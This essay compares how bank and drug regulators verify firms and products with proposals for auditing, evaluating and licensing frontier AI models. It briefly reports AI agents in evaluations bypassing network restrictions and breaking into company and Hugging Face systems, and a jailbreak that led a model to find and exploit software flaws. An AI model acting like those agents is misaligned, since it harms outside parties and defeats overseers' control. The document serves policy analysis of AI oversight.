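# Can the verification methods of banking and drug regulation be used to assess AI?

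## What it means to verify a bank, a drug or an AI system

Banks and drug companies make claims that their customers cannot check. A bank reports that its borrowers will repay their loans, and a drug company reports that its pill lowers blood pressure and does not harm the liver. Governments employ officials to check such claims. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and several other agencies do this for banks, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does it for medicines. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make comparable claims, for example that a new model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. Since 2023, some scientists and company heads have proposed checking these claims the way officials check those of banks or drug companies.

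The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of such firms in the United States at five to ten and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Verification and the activities around it

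Verification means that someone outside the firm uses evidence to check whether a claim the firm makes about its product or conduct is true. A company's review of its own figures does not count, however careful, and neither does an outsider's review of the company's summary alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses the word in almost the same sense. Its example is a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model, which an auditor can check against the developer's records.

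An evaluation is a structured test that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. A developer can evaluate its own model and publish the score, but verifying that score requires someone else to repeat the test or review the logs. Verification can also happen without testing the model, as when an outsider checks whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised.

Four other activities overlap with verification, and the examples below show where each one differs.

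| Activity | What comes out of it | Bank | Drug | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A finding that a claim is true or false | An examiner opens loan files to see whether borrowers are repaying the loans that the bank reports as sound | An inspector compares a trial's reported results with the patients' hospital records | An outsider compares a developer's figure for training compute with its computing logs |
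| Evaluation or other test | A measurement | A stress test estimates the bank's losses in a severe recession | A trial measures how far a pill lowers blood pressure | A tester counts the security flaws that a model finds in a set of programs |
| Audit | An opinion on records and claims | Accountants examine the annual accounts | A quality auditor examines how a clinic ran its part of a trial | An outside team examines whether a developer followed its own safety policy |
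| Supervision | Continuing knowledge of a firm, and orders to it | Federal Reserve staff follow one large bank all year | FDA staff return to a factory and read reports of side effects | Evaluators with lasting access inside a developer come closest, though they cannot give orders |
| Approval | Permission or refusal | An authority grants or refuses a bank's charter | The FDA authorises or refuses a new drug | Under proposals for an "FDA for AI", a regulator could refuse a model's release |
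| Certification | A statement that something meets a published standard | A certifier confirms that the bank's information security meets an international standard | A European inspectorate certifies a factory's manufacturing practice | A certifier confirms that a developer's security controls meet a standard |

An audit usually contains many acts of verification, but only as many as the auditor has time and access for. The public takes a clean financial audit to mean that there is no fraud, but the auditor has promised much less. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap and have long struggled with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four levels of assurance for AI. At the higher levels, auditors check more claims directly instead of taking them on trust, aiming to rule out deception as well as error.

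Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials with wide access to information and discretion over what to ask and order. Supervisors verify some of what a bank tells them, but they can also order changes. If a bank truthfully reports that it holds too little capital, the supervisor will still demand that it raise more.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A duty to test does not meet this definition alone. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required AI developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on them.

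How much a certificate verifies depends on who examined the system and how thoroughly. The European Union's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a system it classes as high-risk can enter the market, and Fortune (2026) described this as something developers must complete. If a developer does the assessment alone, the resulting document records the developer's claim without verifying it.

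All of these activities require verification capacity, which means the legal access, money, staff, methods and data that let a body verify claims in practice. For example, a regulator may have the right to demand a model's training records but have no staff who can interpret them.

### A fixed product and a changing firm

A drug regulator checks a fixed product for a stated use. The tablet on sale contains the same molecule as the tablet in the trial, and the approval names the disease it treats. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators govern the molecule even more than the firm. Regulators can also pool data from thousands of patients because all of them took the same drug.

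A bank supervisor has no fixed object to examine, because a bank's loans, deposits and trading positions change every day. A loan that is harmless at a well-funded bank may also be dangerous at one with thin reserves. So the supervisor checks the firm and how it manages risk: whether the managers know what risks the bank is carrying, who can limit those risks, and whether the bank would survive a bad year. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter.

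Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by how risk arises. A failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory will not, in most circumstances, become riskier because of something the company does. This is less true of the next batch, which is one reason drug regulators inspect factories as well as molecules. Bank authorities also decide in advance who may open a bank, so the two kinds of regulator differ in emphasis, but each does some of the other's work.

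### How developers make, test and release a frontier model

To pre-train a frontier model, the developer runs text representing nearly the entire internet through a program that learns to predict the next fragment of text. The result is a file of numbers, the model's weights. In post-training, the developer then changes the model's behaviour with examples of good answers, human ratings, and practice on difficult problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pre-training once took about 99 per cent of the computing, but by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow.

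An AI system's abilities depend on more than its model's weights. Developers add software around the model, called scaffolding, which may let it search the web, run programs or work through a long task as an agent. They also choose how much computing the model may use on each question, known as inference compute, and on many tasks the same model does reliably better with more.

Developers test a model during and after training. Some of this is red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company usually publishes selected results in a document called a system card. Meanwhile, its own staff may already be using the model, including for research on the next one. Release can mean selling access to a model that stays on the company's servers or publishing the weights for anyone to copy. Release can also be partial. Posner's *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate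 Drugs* recounts that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which could find and exploit hidden flaws in software, it delayed the public release and shared the model with more than 40 organisations.

The developer is the main assessor of its own model. It has the best access to the model but also the clearest conflict of interest, because it wants the model on the market. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

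Private evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, are more independent but have less access. Most can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings. A developer that grants more access typically does so under an individual contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what the evaluator may publish. Some evaluators also take money from the companies they assess. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists this conflict of interest among the weaknesses of the present arrangement.

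Government institutes form the remaining group, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is the best evidence so far that outside testing of frontier models does some good. But in these cases the developer agreed to the test and was willing to act on the results, so they are little evidence of how testing would work with a developer unwilling to do either.

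### Whether a frontier developer is more like a drug company or a bank

It is reasonable to treat an AI model like a drug, because training gives it many of its dangerous properties before any customer sees it, and customers have little ability to detect them. Release is also a definite point at which someone could refuse approval. The case is strongest for models with published weights, because a supervisor at the developer's offices cannot control how other people modify or use their copies, so the check has to come before release.

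But an AI product is hard to define. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training or new scaffolding can change a model's risks, which leaves a regulator unsure when a changed model counts as a new one that needs a new approval. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, faced a similar problem. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its strength to new post-training methods and to longer computing on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

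They conclude that the law should regulate companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and should cover their activities as a whole. Some of the risks they have in mind don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a valuable training method, or a developer might own one highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Together, the two models could pose a danger that neither poses alone.

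Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A failed drug candidate is unlikely to hurt anyone while it sits on a shelf, but these agents caused harm during testing, before there was any release for a regulator to refuse.

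A frontier developer therefore resembles both a bank and a drug maker. An assessor has to examine the model itself to learn whether it can help design a pathogen, because a review of the company's committees would not reveal this. The assessor also has to examine the company to learn whether it would notice its own agents breaking into another firm's computers, which cannot be learned by testing the finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue hardest for regulating the firm, still allow for some requirements on the properties of models.

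### How the comparison entered the debate

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent AI industry critic, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Marcus later recalled in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that the senators seemed receptive but nothing happened. Researchers then treated the analogy more cautiously. The AI Now Institute (2024) thought the FDA was more useful as a source of lessons than as a road map, and Carpenter and Ezell asked which features of the drug industry make approval regulation workable there.

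The appearance of Mythos revived the idea in Washington. According to Marcus, the White House then introduced some testing before release, but without the independence, transparency, breadth or compulsion that he considers critical. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under the supervision of a federal agency. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that developers would at first share models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Although the body would be modelled on a financial regulator, its first task would be to check products.

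In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company in September to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. He cited the supervisors who work within banks as a precedent. The evaluators would check safety practices and training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, which makes them different from bank supervisors.

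*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton thinks society should ask at least as much of AI as it does of drugs, which a company can sell only after convincing the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars. Marcus and Hinton thus model AI oversight on checks of a product, while Amodei models it mainly on checks of a firm.

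### When a practice carries over

A practice from banking or medicine can work for AI only if the conditions it depends on exist or can be created. Applying this test means identifying those conditions, checking whether they exist among AI developers and, where they don't, asking who could create them and how.

Drug regulation depends on the regulator knowing when a company is testing something new. This condition is met partly because the law requires a drug under study in the United States to have a registered status with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell stress this point, and they treat the poor fit between drug regulation and AI as a list of conditions that are not yet met but might be later. A developer could hide a training run more easily than a drug company could hide a trial on thousands of patients, but the largest runs need so much hardware that the firms renting it out may be able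 to detect them. The condition could therefore be partly met for AI, though someone would have to find another way to detect runs by developers that own their data centres.

Drug regulators know a great deal about how medicines damage the liver because doctors and scientists have measured it for decades. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI models, which have some abilities that nobody designed or reliably predicted. Legal powers and a larger budget would help a regulator start such a record, but the measurements have to come from research that is still under way.

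The lack of a law today is a weaker objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision also began by agreement among the banks, and it became binding only later. But the test does require a believable account of how the missing condition would come about, including who would pay for it and what would happen to a developer that declined to take part.

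## How bank and drug regulators became able to check firms

American bank examiners have been building their ability to check firms since the 1850s, and American drug regulators since the 1900s. Both need legal access, money, staff, methods and data. They also depend on an outside profession, such as accountancy or medical statistics, for recruits and for people who can tell them when they are wrong. Congress could supply some of these with a single vote, but others took decades to develop.

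### Banks: from mutual checks to federal examiners

New York's banks checked one another before the federal government checked any of them. In 1853 they founded a clearing house, where clerks met daily to settle the cheques drawn on each bank. Because a weak member could leave the others unpaid, members had to report on their financial condition, and a committee could examine a doubtful bank's books or expel it. In a panic, members also lent to one another under a joint guarantee, so each could lose money if another failed.

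But no bank had to join. In 1903 the clearing house told the city's trust companies, lightly regulated competitors of the banks, to hold more cash if they wanted to keep using its services. Most of them left instead. In the panic of October 1907 the clearing house examined and supported its own members, but the worst runs were at trust companies. The financier J. P. Morgan sent a team to examine the Knickerbocker Trust. When the team could not finish in time, he declined to lend and the company closed. The team had more time to examine the Trust Company of America, and Morgan's group rescued it after the team judged it solvent.

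Federal bank examination began in 1863, when Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to charter and examine national banks. Congress mainly wanted a uniform currency and buyers for its Civil War bonds. The examiners were paid from fees charged to the banks they examined. Banks learned to make their balance sheets look better for reporting dates they knew in advance, so in 1869 Congress had the Comptroller require some reports for past dates of his choosing.

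About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and Congress responded with federal deposit insurance. The new Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) would lose money whenever an insured bank failed, so it had its own reason to examine banks carefully. It had about three months to examine almost 8,000 state-chartered banks before the insurance began in January 1934. It met that deadline largely because decades of state and federal bank examination had already trained people to do the work.

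Supervisors in different countries had no common method until the 1980s. In June 1974 German officials closed Herstatt, a bank that had received marks from other banks but had not yet paid them the dollars it owed in return. Within months, the central bank governors of the leading economies set up the Basel Committee. The committee cannot bind anyone, but national authorities write its standards into their own rules. Its 1988 accord gave supervisors a shared measure of capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, and set the minimum at 8 per cent of assets weighted by risk.

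After the 2008 financial crisis, US supervisors ran 19 of the largest banks through the same stress test and published each bank's result. Congress made such tests an annual requirement in 2010. In Europe, a government debt crisis led the euro countries to put their largest banks under the supervision of the European Central Bank (ECB) in November 2014. Before taking over, the ECB had supervisors and outside auditors examine the loan files of 130 banks. The review cut the stated value of the banks' assets by about €48 billion, and 25 banks were found to be short of capital. The banks had already published audited accounts for the same date. Stricter definitions explain part of the difference, but the review is still good evidence that examiners with access to the underlying files find things that don't show up in ordinary reporting.

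### Drugs: from mislabelled bottles to proof that a medicine works

Government chemists were testing food and medicines before they had the power to stop a sale. After magazines exposed quack remedies and filthy meat-packing plants, Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which banned adulterated and mislabelled products. Companies still did not have to test a medicine or ask permission to sell it. Officials had to find the banned product in shops and prove their case in court.

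The FDA began seeking a stronger law in 1933, but the bill stalled for five years. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Its chemist had checked the drug's flavour and appearance but not its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Inspectors could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it had none. The 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and let the FDA inspect factories. But if the agency did not object within a set period, the company could sell the drug.

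Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used these powers to hold up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over prices, and his bill was in trouble when news of the birth defects reached the American public in 1962. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to prove in controlled studies that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

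The new standard also covered drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA could not review them all itself, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. The Academy assembled 30 panels of outside experts to judge some 16,000 claims about what the drugs could treat. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided. A drug was classed as not effective if the evidence for it fell short, even if nobody had proved it useless. Doctors had thus been prescribing hundreds of medicines whose makers could not show that they worked.

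The review took about two decades even with outside help, and some companies fought it as far as the Supreme Court. An AI regulator would also inherit products released before it existed, and it could not withdraw models with published weights the way the FDA withdrew drugs.

### Whether capacity comes only after disaster

| Part of capacity | Banks | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access | By agreement from 1853; by federal law from 1863, to finance a war; extended in 1933 after mass failures | Safety data and factory inspection from 1938, after the poisoned elixir; proof of effectiveness from 1962, after thalidomide |
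| Secure funding | Fees from examined banks, from 1863 | Annual grants from Congress; company fees from 1992, after complaints about slow reviews |
| Trained staff | Federal examiners from 1863 | Chemists before 1906; many more doctors and statisticians after 1962 |
| Agreed methods | A common US rating scale in 1979; a shared capital measure in 1988; public stress tests in 2009, during the financial crisis | Controlled studies required in 1962; detailed rules for them in 1970 |
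| Accumulated data | Regular reports from the 1860s | Company applications from 1938; the review of older drugs from 1966 |
| Outside profession | Accountants, whose audits became compulsory for companies selling shares to the public in the 1930s | Academic doctors and trial statisticians, in growing numbers after 1962 |

Most of the new legal powers followed a disaster. The main exception is the OCC, which was created to help finance the Civil War. Regulators mostly built their staff, data and methods between crises. Even the emergency laws drew on earlier work. The FDA had been asking for its 1938 powers for years before the poisonings, and Kefauver's bill was already before Congress when thalidomide made the news.

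A law can also lead companies to do research. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This supports passing an AI law before verification methods are mature, since companies may have little reason to do the necessary research without one. The new regulator would still need years to collect evidence.

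A disaster does not reliably give regulators the capacity to check firms. The break-ins by AI agents during testing in 2026 alarmed the British and American governments. In October, Britain promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The White House instead obtained a voluntary accord from six companies in September. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

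### Who pays the regulator

Bank supervisors get most of their money from levies on banks. The OCC gets nearly all of its income from the banks it charters, and the ECB recovers the full cost of its supervision from the banks it oversees. The FDIC draws on the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance. This funding protects supervisors from annual budget fights in the legislature, but it can make them anxious to keep the banks that pay them.

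The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency for savings banks, is the clearest example of the risk of a regulator depending on the firms it oversees for income. A bank could change its regulator by changing its charter, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the thrift office in 2007. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the thrift office's income. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American frontier AI developers. If they shared a regulator's costs equally, each would supply 10 to 20 per cent of its income, about as much as Washington Mutual did.

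Drug companies began paying for reviews in 1992. The FDA then took about two years to review a typical application, which angered companies and people with AIDS. Congress let the agency charge fees and hire several hundred more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data is now around $4.7 million, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

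The usual objection to industry fees is that a regulator will not want to displease the companies that pay it. AI Now Institute raises the more specific concern that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to these companies, which makes it accountable to them for its finances. The agency also negotiates the terms of the fees with the industry every five years, before Congress renews them. However, a company cannot take its application to another American agency, and it pays the review fee whether or not the FDA approves the application.

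Some evidence suggests that the terms attached to a regulator's funding matter. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines caused the harm, and a tax-funded regulator could have accepted the same deadlines. A fee-funded AI regulator would therefore need safeguards on who sets the fee, what the payers get in return, and whether they can switch to another regulator.

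### Staff and budgets

The figures below are rounded, and most of those for the bank and drug agencies predate the cuts that began in 2025.

| Body | Staff | Annual money and its source |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug centre | 5,000 to 6,000 (2024) | Just over $2 billion for the human drugs programme; company fees and taxes |
| OCC | About 3,500 (2024) | About $1.2 billion; levies on banks |
| FDIC | About 6,000 (2024) | Almost $3 billion, including its insurance work; premiums from banks |
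| Federal Reserve | About 500 in the Washington supervision division (2025), plus examiners at 12 regional banks | The Federal Reserve's own income |
| ECB supervisory arm | More than 1,000, plus staff of national supervisors | About €680 million (2024); levies on banks |
| US government AI centre | A few dozen | $10 million; taxes |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About $80 million before the October increase; taxes |
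| EU AI Office | About 125, only some of them on frontier models (2025) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| METR and Apollo Research, private evaluators | A few dozen each (2025) | METR says it takes no money from frontier developers |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The OCC spends about 120 times as much as the American centre, but it oversees about 1,000 banks, so it spends an average of only about $1.2 million on each, with far more going to the largest. Divided among five to ten developers, the American centre's budget comes to $1 million to $2 million each, and the British institute's to $8 million to $16 million. By this measure, Britain spends at least as much per developer as the ECB does per bank, about €6 million.

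The comparison makes the AI institutes look somewhat stronger than they are, because they must do much of the research themselves and pay for the computing to run their tests, while a bank examiner can apply methods that others worked out long ago. Even so, Britain's most serious gap is probably legal power. The country's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

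The American centre has problems besides funding. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, some people expect closer ties to the president to bring the centre more money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings.

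The older agencies are shrinking too. In March 2025 the US health department said it would cut about 3,500 FDA staff but spare drug reviewers and inspectors. Many of those who left, however, had supported the reviewers' and inspectors' work. The FDIC planned to cut about a fifth of its staff, and the Federal Reserve decided to shrink its Washington supervision division to about 350 people by the end of 2026. All three federal bank supervisors also stopped examining banks for reputational risk and told examiners to focus on material financial risks. Officials argue that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork. Whether or not they are right, capacity that took generations to build can shrink within a year or two, and experienced examiners are slow to replace.

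### The shortage of trusted evaluators

Under the September accord, six companies have each promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also set dates for forming internal safety teams, adopting minimum standards for technical controls and holding board reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

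Few organisations could do this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. For example, METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

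Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. Bank and drug regulators also hire from industry. But a bank examiner who leaves can join any of thousands of banks, and accountants don't depend on any single client for their careers. AI evaluators have only a handful of possible employers with models comparable to the ones they test, so personal ties are harder to avoid.

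Other candidates also have weaknesses. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, but Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and neglect issues such as how often a model writes insecure software. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These reviewers would have the expertise, but each company would have to open its most valuable product to a rival.

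The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres the US government already funds, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's classified tests of models' cyber abilities. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers' money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. At present the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside party can catch mistakes. Using the centres looks like the quickest way to add independent staff in the United States, though it would cover only one kind of risk, and developers would still choose whether to take part.

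### A brokerage regulator as the model for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a FINRA-style body meant to solve the staffing problem with industry money. He wrote that most of the funding would probably have to come from companies to attract top technical people and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, but submission would later become a condition of deploying them in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that within days the Trump administration was also considering an independent watchdog of this kind.

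FINRA's predecessor dates from 1939, after Congress authorised brokers to police themselves under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA took its present form in 2007. It has about 4,000 staff, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from within it. Despite these protections, a committee of the board found in 2009 that staff had failed to pursue credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud.

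The plan for AI has since lost some of these features. The developers first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies now intend to launch a body without federal oversight by early 2027. It would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said how it would enforce the standards. Without an overseer like the SEC, the body would resemble the New York clearing house more than FINRA.

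Critics differ over what is wrong with this. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, since the rules they write could burden smaller competitors. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares company-funded evaluation to credit ratings before 2008, when issuers paid the agencies that graded their bonds. It proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment, but having only neutral funders pay the people who define what counts as safe.

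This remedy addresses the worst conflict of interest but not the shortage of staff. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, people able to test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are scarce and increasingly work for the developers. They would also lack settled methods, whereas FINRA's examiners started with account books and a long-established accounting profession.

The law limits the power such a body could have. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks existing government systems are unsuited to detecting frontier risks. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he asks whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional. American courts have generally allowed private bodies to help regulate only under a government agency's supervision. In 2024 a federal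 appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A wholly voluntary AI body would avoid much of this difficulty, but a developer that disliked its findings could leave, as most of New York's trust companies did in 1903.

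## Permission before release

New York's trust companies could leave the clearing house in 1903 and stay in business, but a drug company cannot legally sell a new medicine in the United States without the FDA's permission. The FDA's power to refuse affects what companies do years before the agency makes a decision.

### One sleeping pill's path to the market

Suvorexant, a sleeping pill that Merck sells as Belsomra, went through every stage of approval, including a refusal. Merck first tested the drug on animals, then applied to the FDA for Investigational New Drug status with the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying unless the FDA orders it to wait.

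Human trials usually have three phases. In phase I, Merck gave suvorexant to small groups of volunteers to learn what doses people could tolerate. In phase II, it compared four doses, from 10 to 80 milligrams, with a dummy pill in 254 people with insomnia. Phase III trials use many more patients to confirm the benefit and reveal less common side effects. Merck ran two three-month trials with about 2,000 patients in all, and a year-long trial with almost 800. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, mostly because their makers stop developing them.

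Merck applied for approval in August 2012. An application includes the results for individual patients, a description of the manufacturing and a proposed label. FDA reviewers reanalyse the data. The agency aimed to answer within ten months. For a new molecule today, it first takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete, then aims to answer within ten months, or six for a priority drug. If the FDA misses its target, the company still has to wait for a decision.

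In July 2013 the FDA refused to approve suvorexant, Merck's sleeping drug. It accepted that the drug helped people sleep, but decided that Merck had not shown the 30 and 40 milligram doses to be safe. It also told Merck to offer a 10 milligram starting dose, which the company had not tested in phase III. One concern was driving the next morning. In a driving test that Merck ran at the FDA's request, some people were too sleepy to finish. The agency approved the drug in August 2014 at doses of up to 20 milligrams, with a label that warns about next-day driving. The FDA can also order more studies after approval.

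### Why the power to refuse produces evidence

An invented example shows how this power changes a company's choices. Suppose a company thinks its new drug has an even chance of working. Doctors cannot tell whether it works, so it would earn $800 million either way. A trial to find out costs $100 million. If the company can sell the drug without permission, the trial can only lose it money. If a regulator refuses untested drugs, the company earns nothing without the trial. With the trial, it can expect $300 million (half of $800 million, minus the cost), so it runs the trial. If the company privately believed the drug had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the trial would lose $20 million on average, and the company would drop the drug.

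Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting made a formal model of this kind in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). In the model, the company knows more than the regulator about its product, but the regulator sees every test. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would on its own, so the company tests more than it otherwise would.

Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, treat research as a process in which each result raises or lowers confidence in the product. The company pays for the research as it goes and can stop at any time, and the regulator approves the product once confidence is high enough. Requiring more confidence leads to more research up to a point, after which companies abandon products that might have been good. In the invented example, a trial that cost $500 million would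 lead the company to abandon a drug with an even chance of working. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when research is expensive enough, society is better off leaving the decision to the company.

That result supports requiring permission before AI models are released, because testing a frontier model is cheap compared with building one. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers for far less than a single frontier model can cost to build.

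Companies also need the same regulator's approval for their later products. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire. Even a very profitable company therefore has a reason to behave well when dealing with the FDA. AI developers depend even more on their newest products, so a regulator that could refuse the next model would have strong influence over them.

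The theory applies less well to the content of the tests. A drug company has to show that its drug has an effect, and a careless trial makes the effect harder to detect. An AI developer would have to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and careless testing makes this easier because testers who do not try hard will find nothing. A regulator's power to refuse release would therefore lead developers to run more tests, but not harder ones, unless the regulator designed or ran the tests itself. Drug safety has the same problem, so it mattered that the FDA asked for the driving tests.

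### American powers over release in 2026

No US law lets the government refuse the release of an AI model based on test results. In June 2026, the government nevertheless had two models withdrawn and delayed the wide release of others.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which officials help to choose. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in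 the industry had wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Because the test covers only cyber abilities, a model could be dangerous in biology and still not be covered.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

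The cause was a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the paper also reports that researchers at the government's AI centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

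The company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more requests that are harmless. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The controls ended on 30 June.

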